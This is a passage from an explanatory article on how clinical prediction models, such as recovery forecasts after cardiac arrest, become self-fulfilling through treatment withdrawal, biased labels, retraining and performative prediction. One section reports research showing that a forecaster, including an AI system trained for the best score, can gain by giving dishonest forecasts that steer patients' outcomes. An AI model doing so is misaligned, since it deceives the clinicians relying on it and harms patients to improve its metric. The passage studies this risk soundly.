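Even that check can fail if the patients change in a way that the model's inputs don't capture. Suppose the newer patients with fast tumors are fitter, so that 60% would survive with radiotherapy and 40% without it. Observed survival then exactly matches the model's prediction of 40%, even though the policy of withholding radiotherapy causes 20 additional deaths per 100 of these patients.

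### Two groups and a uniform policy

Most real models sort patients into more than two groups, and the rules for reading the AUC can then give the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital treats 20 patients with a good prognosis, 100 with a middling one and 100 with a poor one, and that 70%, 50% and 30% of them survive, respectively. It then stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%. Survival in the middle group falls to 20%, while the poor-prognosis group, which the treatment wasn't helping, stays at 30%. Thirty more patients die, but the change would count as a benefit under the table's rules because the AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.54. It falls because the middle group now does worse than the group ranked below it.

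The calibration theorem has a similar weakness. When a model uses many facts, different kinds of patients can receive the same prediction. If withdrawing a treatment lowers survival by 20 percentage points for half of these patients and raises it by 20 points for the other half, their average survival doesn't change and the model looks calibrated.

Doctors also rarely treat everyone or no one before a model is introduced. Suppose they treat half the patients in each of two equal groups, and that treatment raises survival from 50% to 70% in the first group and from 20% to 40% in the second. Survival is then 60% and 30%. If doctors adopt a threshold rule and treat all of the first group and none of the second, survival becomes 70% and 20%. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but overall survival remains at 45% because the first group gains what the second loses. No row of the table covers this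 case.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave other kinds of features and earlier policies to future work. They recommend the table only when a hospital has already deployed a model without proper evaluation, to judge whether it may have done harm. For new models, they prefer trials that randomly assign some caregivers to use the model. They also criticize regulators' monitoring plans for focusing on predictive accuracy.

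The researchers ran simulations to test whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme conditions. They kept the two groups and the uniform earlier policy but varied the size of the groups, the difference in risk between them and the effect of treatment. No single factor multiplied or divided the odds of the outcome by more than 2.5. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared at many sizes of treatment effect, even without large differences in effect between the groups. Some gained more than 0.1 in AUC. In 764 of the 4,632 settings, the treatment made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, a case for which the proof gives no general result. The AUC held steady or rose in 244 of those settings.

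These counts depend on values the researchers chose, and the paper used no patient data, so the counts can't show how often hospitals deploy such models. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, told the Science Media Centre in 2025 that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use AI models of this kind very widely.

In simulations for *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a model's measured accuracy increased as its predictions had more influence on the outcome. A model that maximizes accuracy under these conditions may prescribe too much or too little care. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from a completed trial to estimate how an untested model would affect patients. The method assumes that clinicians trust a better-performing model more, and that this trust improves outcomes when a prediction is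 correct. The second assumption is reasonable for an alert about a treatable illness, but it fails for the radiotherapy model because a correct forecast of early death can still lead doctors to withhold treatment that would have helped.

The definition of harm compares outcomes with those under the old policy, which is the main difficulty in applying it to life support. Suppose the hospital in the worked example of 1,000 comatose patients had always withdrawn care from the 400 with a poor prognosis, even before it built a model. There are no recoveries among them in the records, so the model predicts a 0% chance of recovery and doctors continue to withdraw care. The model's AUC does not change, it is perfectly calibrated before and after deployment, and no group does worse than before. The model is harmless by these definitions, although 32 of every 400 such patients still die when they could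 have recovered.

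## Training a model when the outcome was never observed

Most hospitals' records are less one-sided than those in the last example, since doctors usually continue treatment for some patients with a poor prognosis. But a developer training a recovery model on them still has to decide how to handle the patients whose treatment ended. The developer can count their deaths as poor outcomes, ask experts how likely they were to recover, or exclude these patients, with or without giving extra weight to similar patients whose treatment continued.

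Patient counts in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* show how much this choice matters. On arrival, 1,251 of the Pittsburgh patients were in the most severe category of coma, with loss of brainstem reflexes. Of these, 63 recovered and 237 had a known poor outcome. The other 951 died after withdrawal, of organ failure or after another cardiac arrest, and nobody knows how many could have recovered. A model that used only this category would give the next such patient one of these chances of recovery:

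| Handling of the 951 deaths | Calculation | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Count as poor outcomes | 63 of 1,251 | 5% |
| Leave out | 63 of 300 | 21% |
| Leave out and reweight the other 300 | 63 of 300 | 21% |
| Use expert estimates, supposing they average 3% | (63 + 28.5) of 1,251 | 7% |

Reweighting doesn't change the estimate here because all 300 patients get the same weight. It could if the model also used other facts, such as age, and gave more weight to those of the 300 who most resembled the 951.

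### Counting the deaths

Biomedical researchers routinely count deaths after doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment as poor outcomes, which assumes that every decision to withdraw was correct. A model trained this way learns which patients doctors stopped treating as well as which patients could not recover. Doctors withdraw treatment more often from older patients, for instance, so the model will probably exaggerate how much age reduces the chance of recovery. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this assumption makes little sense if the model is meant to improve on doctors' decisions.

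In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 1,254 comatose patients at two American centers, 29% of whom awakened. One of their models treated failure to awaken after withdrawal as a true outcome. Another predicted time to awakening and censored patients at withdrawal, meaning that it treated what would have happened next as unknown. The first model was systematically more pessimistic about patients at high risk of withdrawal. Because the researchers put both sets of predictions on a common scale, the comparison shows which patients the first model rated less likely to awaken, but not by how many percentage points.

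It also doesn't show that the second model was right. Censoring assumes that patients whose treatment ended had the same prospects as patients with similar records who were still being treated. If doctors noticed bad signs that weren't in the records, the censored model overestimates patients' prospects.

A related method predicts several outcomes separately. In *Stepwise Fine and Gray*, Shen, Elmer and Chen (2025) trained a model on 2,278 patients to forecast awakening, death after withdrawal, and death despite full support. This distinguishes the two kinds of death and uses every patient's data. But the forecast for awakening is the chance that a patient wakes before anything else happens, including withdrawal. If doctors always withdraw treatment early from a certain kind of patient, that chance is close to zero regardless of the patient's capacity to recover.

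In *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, De-Arteaga and Elmer explain that models learn doctors' mistaken beliefs when developers don't account for treatment decisions. The problem is common because hospital data omit many of the actions that affect a patient's outcome. Doctors and the model may then reinforce each other's mistakes, and the model can add new ones when its incorrect predictions change treatment.

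### Leaving patients out

Excluding the patients whose treatment ended avoids guessing their outcomes, but the model then learns from a group with an unusually high recovery rate. Of the 960 Pittsburgh patients with known outcomes, 620 (65%) recovered.

Exclusion can even reverse a model's ranking of patients, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found in research on heart disease. Some blocked arteries leave no trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blockage with an invasive test, and they usually order it for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a higher rate of disease. An example with invented numbers shows how:

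| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with disease | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Tested patients with disease | 45 of 140 (32%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Untested patients with disease | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would predict higher risk for those with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one, although the reverse is true for untested patients.

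Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on patients who had the invasive test. The AUC for predicting which of these patients would need a stent or bypass surgery was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for predicting death or another major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance. The difference in outcomes could account for some of the drop. However, models trained only on types of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71, so the change of outcome probably doesn't explain all of it.

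Something similar could happen after cardiac arrest. When doctors continue treating a patient with bad test results, they may have seen a hopeful sign that isn't in the data, such as a slight movement. Among patients with known outcomes, bad results would then look less serious than they are. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model trained only on accepted cases, such as approved loans, can end up arbitrarily far from the performatively stable model, which is the one that best fits the data its own use produces.

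### Reweighting the rest

Inverse probability weighting has the same two requirements here as in clinical trials. First, the recorded facts must account for which outcomes are missing. This assumption is called selection on observables, and the common alternatives to weighting also rely on it, according to *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026). Second, doctors must have continued treating some patients of every kind.

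Schoeffer and colleagues report that their Pittsburgh data met neither condition. Some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that they had almost no chance of continued treatment. Treatment decisions also depended on information missing from the data, including what families told the doctors.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and acknowledges that this would leave the model less data to learn from. This would partly exclude those outcomes, and the right weight can't be determined from the records. In the example of 1,251 patients, counting each of the 951 deaths as half a patient would raise the estimated chance of recovery from 5% to 8%, and excluding them entirely would raise it to 21%.

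### Ten models with the same accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose between these methods by checking the results. They trained ten random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and varied only how the models handled the 1,650 of 2,676 patients whose outcomes were unknowable because of withdrawal. Six of the ten models used estimates from the panel of experts who had reviewed the Pittsburgh deaths. Three such estimates were available for each of 1,428 patients.

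All ten models had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927 on patients with known outcomes, so there was no reason to prefer any of them based on that test. The researchers then counted how many of the patients whose life support had been withdrawn were given a 1% chance of recovery or less by each model. Doctors often use this threshold when deciding whether to continue life support. The table covers seven of the models.

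| Handling of withdrawn patients | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as poor outcomes | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left out, others reweighted | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Given the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Given the average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Given the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
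| Included only if all three experts put the chance at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

The alternatives to averaging the experts' estimates also rest on assumptions. Taking the highest estimate assumes that the most hopeful expert is right. Including patients only when the experts agree assumes that experts who agree are correct, though they could all be making the same mistake.

For 323 of the withdrawn patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. The model that counted withdrawals as poor outcomes disagreed most with the one that copied the outcome of the most similar known patient. They disagreed this way about 202 patients, and for 40 of these the second model put the chance of recovery above 50%.

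The models ranked patients in different orders, so the differences between them weren't just a matter of some giving lower estimates overall. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. For one patient, the model trained on the most hopeful expert estimated a chance of more than 70%, and the nearest-match model estimated less than 5%. For another patient, the nearest-match model's estimate was the higher of the two. The models also disagreed about patients with known outcomes, but less often and by smaller amounts.

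The very low shares for the models trained on expert estimates are partly due to how the researchers coded the experts' answers. The experts chose ranges, and the researchers used the top of each range, so "up to 1%" became 1% and "1 to 5%" became 5%. A random forest roughly averages the outcomes of similar patients. If all of those patients are coded as zero, it can predict zero, but a single 5% among several 1% estimates lifts the average above the threshold. The percentages in the table are therefore less informative about how optimistic each model's predictions were overall. The coding rule is also another arbitrary choice that could affect a decision about life support.

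### Training on known outcomes and expert estimates

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, built a small neural network whose reliance on the experts can be adjusted. It used nine facts available early in a patient's care, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. The data came from the records of 2,497 patients at the same Pittsburgh hospital. Of the 1,068 with known outcomes, 726 recovered and 342 did not. The experts had reviewed only the other 1,429, whose outcomes were unknown.

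During training, the model adjusts its predictions to minimize

error on known outcomes + λ × error against expert estimates.

For each patient, the first error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so it is small when that probability is high. A weight, ω, makes errors on patients with known poor outcomes count more. The second error is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the average expert estimate for patients with unknown outcomes. If λ is zero, the expert estimates have no effect on training.

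Raising ω makes the model's predictions more pessimistic even without the experts. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, and with ω at 1 the model is trained on that rate. With ω at 8, each poor outcome counts eight times, so the model is trained as if only 21% had recovered, and with ω at 32, as if 6% had.

Shen and colleagues trained 42 versions, with ω from 1 to 32 and λ from 0 to 4, and always tested a model on patients it had not been trained on. For patients with known outcomes, they used the AUC and the Brier score. For patients with unknown outcomes, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate.

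| Version | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Mean gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The first and last versions rank patients with known outcomes almost equally well but give very different probabilities. On patients with unknown outcomes, the first version differs from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points. Since the experts' estimates were mostly near zero, nearly all of that gap must come from the first version predicting higher chances of recovery. The last version comes within about 5 points of the experts, but its probabilities for patients with known outcomes are poor. Its Brier score on those patients is 0.407, much worse than the 0.218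 it would get by giving every one of them a 68% chance of recovery. A model would also score 0.407 if it gave everyone who recovered a 23% chance and everyone else no chance.

The conflict arises partly because the model receives so little information about each patient. Among patients in the most severe category of coma, 21% of those with known outcomes recovered, while the experts typically gave those with unknown outcomes less than a 1% chance of recovery. The experts had seen brain scans and brain-wave recordings, which may show why treatment continued for some patients and not others. A model without that information has to give similar probabilities to both groups, so its predictions can't move closer to the observed outcomes without moving further from the experts' estimates.

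### Decisions near the 1% threshold

None of the measures in the table counts how many patients get a forecast on the wrong side of the 1% threshold. A patient who would recover but gets a forecast of 23% adds a lot to the Brier score, yet that forecast is far above the threshold and would not by itself lead to withdrawal. A much smaller error can matter more when the chance of recovery is low. If the experts put a patient's chance at 4%, a prediction of 0.5% is closer in percentage points than a prediction of 12%, but only the 0.5% prediction puts the patient below the threshold.

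Shen and colleagues therefore also checked whether predictions fell above 1%. All the experts had put the chance of recovery above 1% for 225 patients and at or below 1% for 518, and they disagreed about the other 686. The moderate version kept the predictions for these groups somewhat separate. Stronger reliance on the experts pushed predictions for all three groups toward the bottom of the scale, including those for the 225 patients. The median prediction for those 225 usually stayed above 1%, but predictions for up to half of them could still have been at or below 1%.

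How the experts' answers are coded also matters. Shen and colleagues used the top of each range, as Schoeffer and colleagues had. When they tried the middle or bottom, the mean gaps changed by no more than 0.03, and the versions that used the experts still came much closer to the experts' answers. But they did not retrain the models with the new values. For an expert who answered "1 to 5%", using the bottom of the range would change the training target from 5%, well above the threshold, to exactly 1%.

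### Copying the experts' pessimism

A model trained to match experts may also learn their mistakes, and the matched comparisons suggest that these experts were too pessimistic. If the share of Pittsburgh patients who could have recovered is anywhere near the 17–18% that Lagebrant and colleagues estimated for two trials, the version that stays closest to the experts underestimates the chance of recovery, and the version trained only on known outcomes overestimates it.

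Shen and colleagues accept that the experts may be wrong, so they treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe. They caution that closer agreement with experts does not mean a model has found patients' true chances of recovery. They don't recommend any single version, and want developers to choose openly between accuracy on known outcomes and agreement with experts, based on the clinical harm each kind of error would cause.

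This answer avoids overclaiming, but it gives developers a measure that favors pessimistic predictions. In the same study, models trained to count every unknown outcome as a failure to recover agreed with the experts more closely than models trained on the experts' average estimates. For one standard method, the mean gap from the experts' estimates was 0.140 for the first group of models and 0.164 for the second, and two other methods gave the same result. Because most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, a model can score well by predicting a low chance of recovery for every patient, without learning which patients the experts thought might recover. A developer who uses this measure should also check whether the model separates the 225 patients from the 518.

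Schoeffer and colleagues doubt that better ways of filling in the missing outcomes can solve the problem. They want developers to report how they constructed the outcomes, why they chose that method and which of its assumptions they could check. They also want developers to compare the predictions that other methods would have given. Another suggestion is to predict something that can be known, such as how experts judged similar patients or whether they agreed. The experts' pessimism would still affect such a forecast, but the forecast would no longer be presented as the patient's chance of recovery. Doctors would need a clear explanation of the difference, or they might still read the number as a chance of recovery.

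## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it influenced

In the radiotherapy example, refitting the model to recent patients hid the harm the model had caused, because those patients' outcomes already reflected its forecasts. If a hospital keeps retraining a model in this way, the harm can become permanent.

Economists debated a similar problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because publishing a forecast changes the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing in *Performative Prediction* (2023). The bottom of a square shows the forecast, from 0 to 100%, and the side shows the outcome it leads to. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right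 edge must touch the diagonal, where the outcome matches the forecast. But the curve may touch the diagonal several times, and the argument does not show whether any of those outcomes is good.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the problem to machine-learning models, which make a separate forecast for each person. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, such as how much weight it gives to age. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the mix of patients and outcomes that results when people use model θ. One patient's record is *z*, and the loss, ℓ(*z*; θ), is the model's error on that record, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

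PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over records *z* from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data stay the same whichever model the developer chooses.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ*, has the lowest average error on the data that θ* itself produces, although another model might have a lower error on the different data that it would produce. Retraining repeats one step, in which the developer fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

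θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(*z*; θ) over D(θₜ).

A model is stable when retraining returns the same model. A hospital can check for stability by refitting the model to its latest records. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that refitting can't show whether a model is optimal, because that would require knowing what would happen under every other model.

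### Two stable forecasts for the same patients

Suppose every patient in a group has an 8% chance of recovery with continued care, and doctors withdraw care whenever the forecast is below 5%. The model gives the whole group a single forecast, *p*, so θ is just that number. If a share *q* of the patients recover, the average squared error is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term remains even when the forecast equals the true rate, because nobody can tell which patients will recover. The second term is the penalty for missing the true rate.

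| Forecast | Doctors' decision | Recovery | Performative risk | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Continue care | 8% | 0.0880 | 8% |
| 8% | Continue care | 8% | 0.0736 | 8% |
| 5% | Continue care | 8% | 0.0745 | 8% |
| 3% | Withdraw care | 0% | 0.0009 | 0% |
| 0% | Withdraw care | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Forecasts of 8% and 0% are both stable. At 8%, doctors continue care and 8% of patients recover. A forecast of 3% leads doctors to withdraw care, all the patients die, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0%, where it stays. The 0% forecast has a perfect score, so it is also performatively optimal. Every forecast that leads to withdrawal scores better than any that leads to care, because death after withdrawal is certain and therefore easy to predict.

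Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to fit. Suppose the hospital now forecasts an 8% chance of recovery and considers switching to 0%. On current patients, the 0% forecast would have an error of 0.08, worse than the existing 0.0736. Its error falls to zero only after the hospital adopts it and the 8% who would have recovered die, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

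With unlimited data, a hospital that starts with a forecast of 8% stays there when it retrains. With limited data, chance can push the forecast below the 5% threshold. Suppose the hospital sets each year's forecast to the previous year's recovery rate among 100 such patients. If the true rate is 8%, there is a 9% chance that four or fewer will recover in a given year. The next forecast is then below 5%, and doctors withdraw care from everyone. None of those patients can recover, so the forecast falls to 0% and stays there. The chance of this happening within ten years is about 61%. A hospital that starts with a forecast of 0% cannot move up to 8% by chance, because none of its patients can recover.

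Larger samples and lower thresholds make the accident less likely. With 1,000 patients a year, the annual chance is well under one in a thousand. With 100 patients and a threshold of 1%, care stops only if nobody recovers, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,000. But a hospital's forecast can also start below the threshold, for instance if its first model was trained on data that counted earlier deaths after withdrawal as failures to recover. The hospital's later records would then contain no evidence against the forecast, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

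### What the convergence theorem requires

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. The condition uses three numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | For one forecast and squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ε, sensitivity | The most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model | Depends on how doctors respond |
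| β, smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data | 2 |
| γ, strong convexity | The least amount by which the loss curves upward as the model changes | 2 |

They measure the shift in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the records to turn one dataset into the other. For outcomes coded as 0 or 1, this is the difference between the two recovery rates. Retraining converges if

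ε < γ/β.

After *k* rounds of retraining, the model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its original distance. Strong convexity ensures that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the fitted model, and low sensitivity ensures that this change shifts the data only slightly, so each round changes the model less than the one before.

For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ/β is 1. The condition then means that changing the forecast by one percentage point must change the recovery rate by less than one point. Suppose that doctors had no threshold but treated patients a little less intensively as the forecast fell, so that each point below 8% lowered the recovery rate by half a point. After an initial forecast of 3%, repeated retraining would give forecasts of 5.5%, 6.75%, 7.375% and so on, halving the gap to 8% each time.

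Moving the forecast across the threshold, from 4.9% to 5%, raises recovery from 0 to 8%, which is 80 times the change in the forecast. Moving it from 4.99% to 5% produces the same rise, which is 800 times the change. No finite ε is large enough for every pair of forecasts, so the theorem does not apply. Retraining still settles after one step in this example, but the starting forecast determines whether 8% of patients recover or none do.

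A jump in the other direction can mean that no stable model exists. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome never happens if the forecast is 50% or more and always happens if it is lower, as with a fully effective treatment that doctors give only to patients at high risk. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's other assumptions does not hold.

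Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that jumps in outcomes are common wherever people act on a threshold. For example, schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

One way around the difficulty is to choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the pooled data the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that a stable mixture always exists, however people respond to the forecasts, and that many standard learning methods find one.

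This guarantees stability but not a good outcome. In the withdrawal example, always forecasting 0% counts as a stable mixture. So does tossing a coin for each patient to choose between forecasts of 8% and 0%. The coin toss has an average error of 0.0368, compared with 0.0384 for 4%, the best single forecast for the pooled data. Chance would decide which half of the patients receive care, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer this to treating everyone or no one.

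The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a more general version in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. This may suit medicine better. If a hospital has withdrawn care from a group of patients for years, its staff may have little practice treating them, and recovery might not return to 8% as soon as care resumes.

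### When the intervention prevents the outcome

Retraining can also go wrong when doctors respond to a forecast by helping the patient. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that correctly identifies a drug as a cause of emergency hospital admissions. Doctors take high-risk patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. A developer then fits a new model to the prescriptions recorded before the doctors acted and the admissions recorded afterwards. The new model underestimates the drug's danger, and if the new model replaces the old one, doctors may leave patients on the drug.

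Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk of admission is 60% without preventive care, and that for each point of predicted risk, doctors provide enough care to lower the actual risk by half a point. The first forecast is 60%, so the risk falls to 30%. A model retrained on these outcomes predicts 30%, so doctors provide less care and the risk rises to 45%. The next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and they approach 40%, where the forecast matches the actual risk after doctors respond to it. If each point of predicted risk instead lowered the actual risk by a full point, the forecasts would alternate between 60% and 0%, and the patient would go without preventive care every second round.

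Liley and colleagues prove that under repeated retraining, the forecast either converges to a value that accounts for its own effect or tends toward oscillating between two values. Even if it converges, acting on it does not generally prevent as many bad outcomes as the available resources allow. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can make its measured performance worse, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

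The proof by Liley and colleagues assumes that a higher predicted risk leads to more intervention and that intervention lowers the risk. With withdrawal, a higher predicted risk of death makes death more likely, so the forecasts do not swing back and forth. A developer who compared successive versions would notice an oscillation, but a survival forecast that falls to 0% and stays there makes the model look as if it has finished learning. Liley and colleagues observe that people generally trust a model more when it appears stable.

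One suggested remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score. If the hospital chooses these patients at random, their outcomes show what happens without the model, but the patients miss any benefit from it. After cardiac arrest, a hold-out set would remove the model's influence but not the influence of the doctors' own forecasts.

### Retraining without the missing outcomes

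A developer might try to keep the forecast from falling to 0% by treating deaths after withdrawal as missing outcomes instead of failures to recover. In the withdrawal example, this would not save anyone, because doctors withdraw care from every patient in the group with a 3% forecast. The developer then has no outcomes to learn from, so the forecast stays at 3%, and doctors withdraw care from the next patients, who also die.

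Retraining on only the observed outcomes can also make a model much worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay a loan. One group makes up 90% of applicants and another makes up 10%. The model has a single adjustable number, from 0 to some limit. Raising it increases the smaller group's predicted chance of repaying and lowers the larger group's by the same amount. If everyone's outcomes are observed, the best setting is 0, which gives both groups a predicted 50% chance of repaying.

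Whenever the number is above 0, the lender rejects the larger group and sees only the smaller group's repayments. Since everyone in the smaller group repays, retraining raises the number to its limit. If the limit is 5, the model gives the larger group a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would. A higher limit makes the error larger, so the result can be arbitrarily far from the stable model. This can happen even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behavior. It does require such a restricted model, because a model with a separate number for each group would have no data on the larger one.

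Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower limit, *l*, and an upper limit, *u*, on each rejected person's chance of a good outcome. The developer then trains the model against a cautious estimate of its error within those limits. For a common type of model, they prove that one round of this training gives a result whose distance from the result with complete data is at most

(*R*/γ) × average of (*u* − *l*), counting observed people as zero.

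Here *R* is the largest size that a person's recorded data can have, and γ is again the curvature of the loss. The average depends on how many outcomes are missing and how little is known about them. In the Pittsburgh data that Schoeffer and colleagues used, withdrawal made 62% of outcomes unknowable. The average would be 0.62 if the limits were 0 and 100% for all of those patients, and 0.062 if experts could justify an upper limit of 10%.

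Over repeated rounds, the model's distance from the true stable model eventually stays below κ/(1 − η), where κ is the largest gap that one round can cause and η is εβ/γ from the convergence condition. This limit is 2κ when η is 0.5 and 10κ when η is 0.9. The proof doesn't show that retraining settles on one model. It also assumes a smooth response to the model, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that threshold-based decisions can break that assumption.

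They tested the method in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The limits for rejected applicants came from accepted applicants with similar credit scores and narrowed to an average width of 0.08. The final model was closer to the stable model than the models from four other methods were. However, the researchers supplied the true figure for how quickly the chance of repayment can change with the credit score. A lender that only accepts people above a threshold cannot learn this figure from its own records, but it could estimate it by accepting a few applicants at random.

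The same approach could correct the forecast in the withdrawal example, depending on the limits. With squared error, the method gives a group with no observed outcomes a forecast near the middle of its limits. If these are 0 and 100%, the new forecast is 50%. Doctors continue care, 8% of patients recover, and the next round of training gives the correct forecast. But if pessimistic experts set the upper limit at 4%, the new forecast is about 2%, and doctors keep withdrawing care, now because of the experts' error rather than the model's. The upper limit has to be at least roughly 10% for the forecast to reach the 5% threshold.

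### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

The forecaster may also be a person, or an AI system trained to earn the best possible score. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when a forecast can influence the outcome.

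Suppose a doctor's forecast affects how hard colleagues try to save a patient, so that lowering the forecast by one percentage point lowers the patient's actual chance of recovery by half a point. A forecast of 30% would be correct and have an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the doctor says 0% instead, the chance of recovery falls to 15% and the expected score improves to 0.15, even though the forecast is now wrong and has halved the patient's chance of recovery.

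Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under broad mathematical conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10 percentage points were common.

Sometimes several honest forecasts are possible. In one example, a newspaper's forecast influences whether customers withdraw their money from a bank, and the chance of a bank run would match a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster choosing among these three would avoid 60% but have no reason to prefer 10%, which probably saves the bank, to 90%, which probably ruins it. The best-scoring honest forecast is always either the lowest or the highest. In the example of withdrawing treatment, it is 0%. That forecast is honest and perfectly accurate, but patients who could have recovered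 die because of it.

For predictions with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. But under such a rule, an error of a given size might cost a forecaster a few cents at one probability and millions of dollars at another. The rule also requires a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast, and no such limit exists when treatment depends on whether the forecast crosses a threshold. With three or more possible outcomes, such as good recovery, severe disability and death, no proper scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty in this way.

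Ordinary retraining does not create the same incentive. It treats the observed outcomes as fixed when fitting the next model, so the starting point, not the score, determines which stable forecast it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer for that reason. But a hospital that uses one model for a year and another the next, then keeps the one with the lower Brier score, is selecting for low performative risk, even if nobody intends it. In the withdrawal example, it would keep the model that forecasts 0%.

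### Welfare is missing from the score

The definition of performative risk does not distinguish a recovery from a death. If continued care led to 92% recovery and withdrawal still led to none, the two correct forecasts would again score 0.0736 and 0.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, even when they influence the outcome abruptly. He warns that such forecasts can be undesirable because they may explain none of the variation in outcomes, while a different forecast could make the outcomes easier to predict. For patients on life support, that concern can favor the more harmful forecast, because the 8% forecast explains none of the variation in who recovers, while the 0% forecast removes the variation by ensuring that nobody does.

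The theory can include welfare because the loss can measure more than error. Perdomo notes that a developer could choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty, *w*, for each death to the squared error. The average loss is then 0.0736 + 0.92*w* with the 8% forecast and *w* with the 0% forecast. The 8% forecast has the lower loss only if *w* is greater than 0.92. A squared error cannot exceed 1, so a death has to count almost as much as the worst possible forecasting error. With a smaller penalty, the hospital would still choose the 0% forecast, under which every patient dies, even though its loss counts deaths.

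Rewarding recovery alone creates a different problem, because every forecast of 5% or more leads to care and the same recovery rate. A false forecast of 60% therefore scores as well as the correct 8%. Families would get the treatment decision that minimizes the loss but not the information they need to judge it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar dilemma, raised by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, in which letting values shape a model's predictions can undermine its credibility, but trying to cancel out the predictions' influence can lose real benefits.

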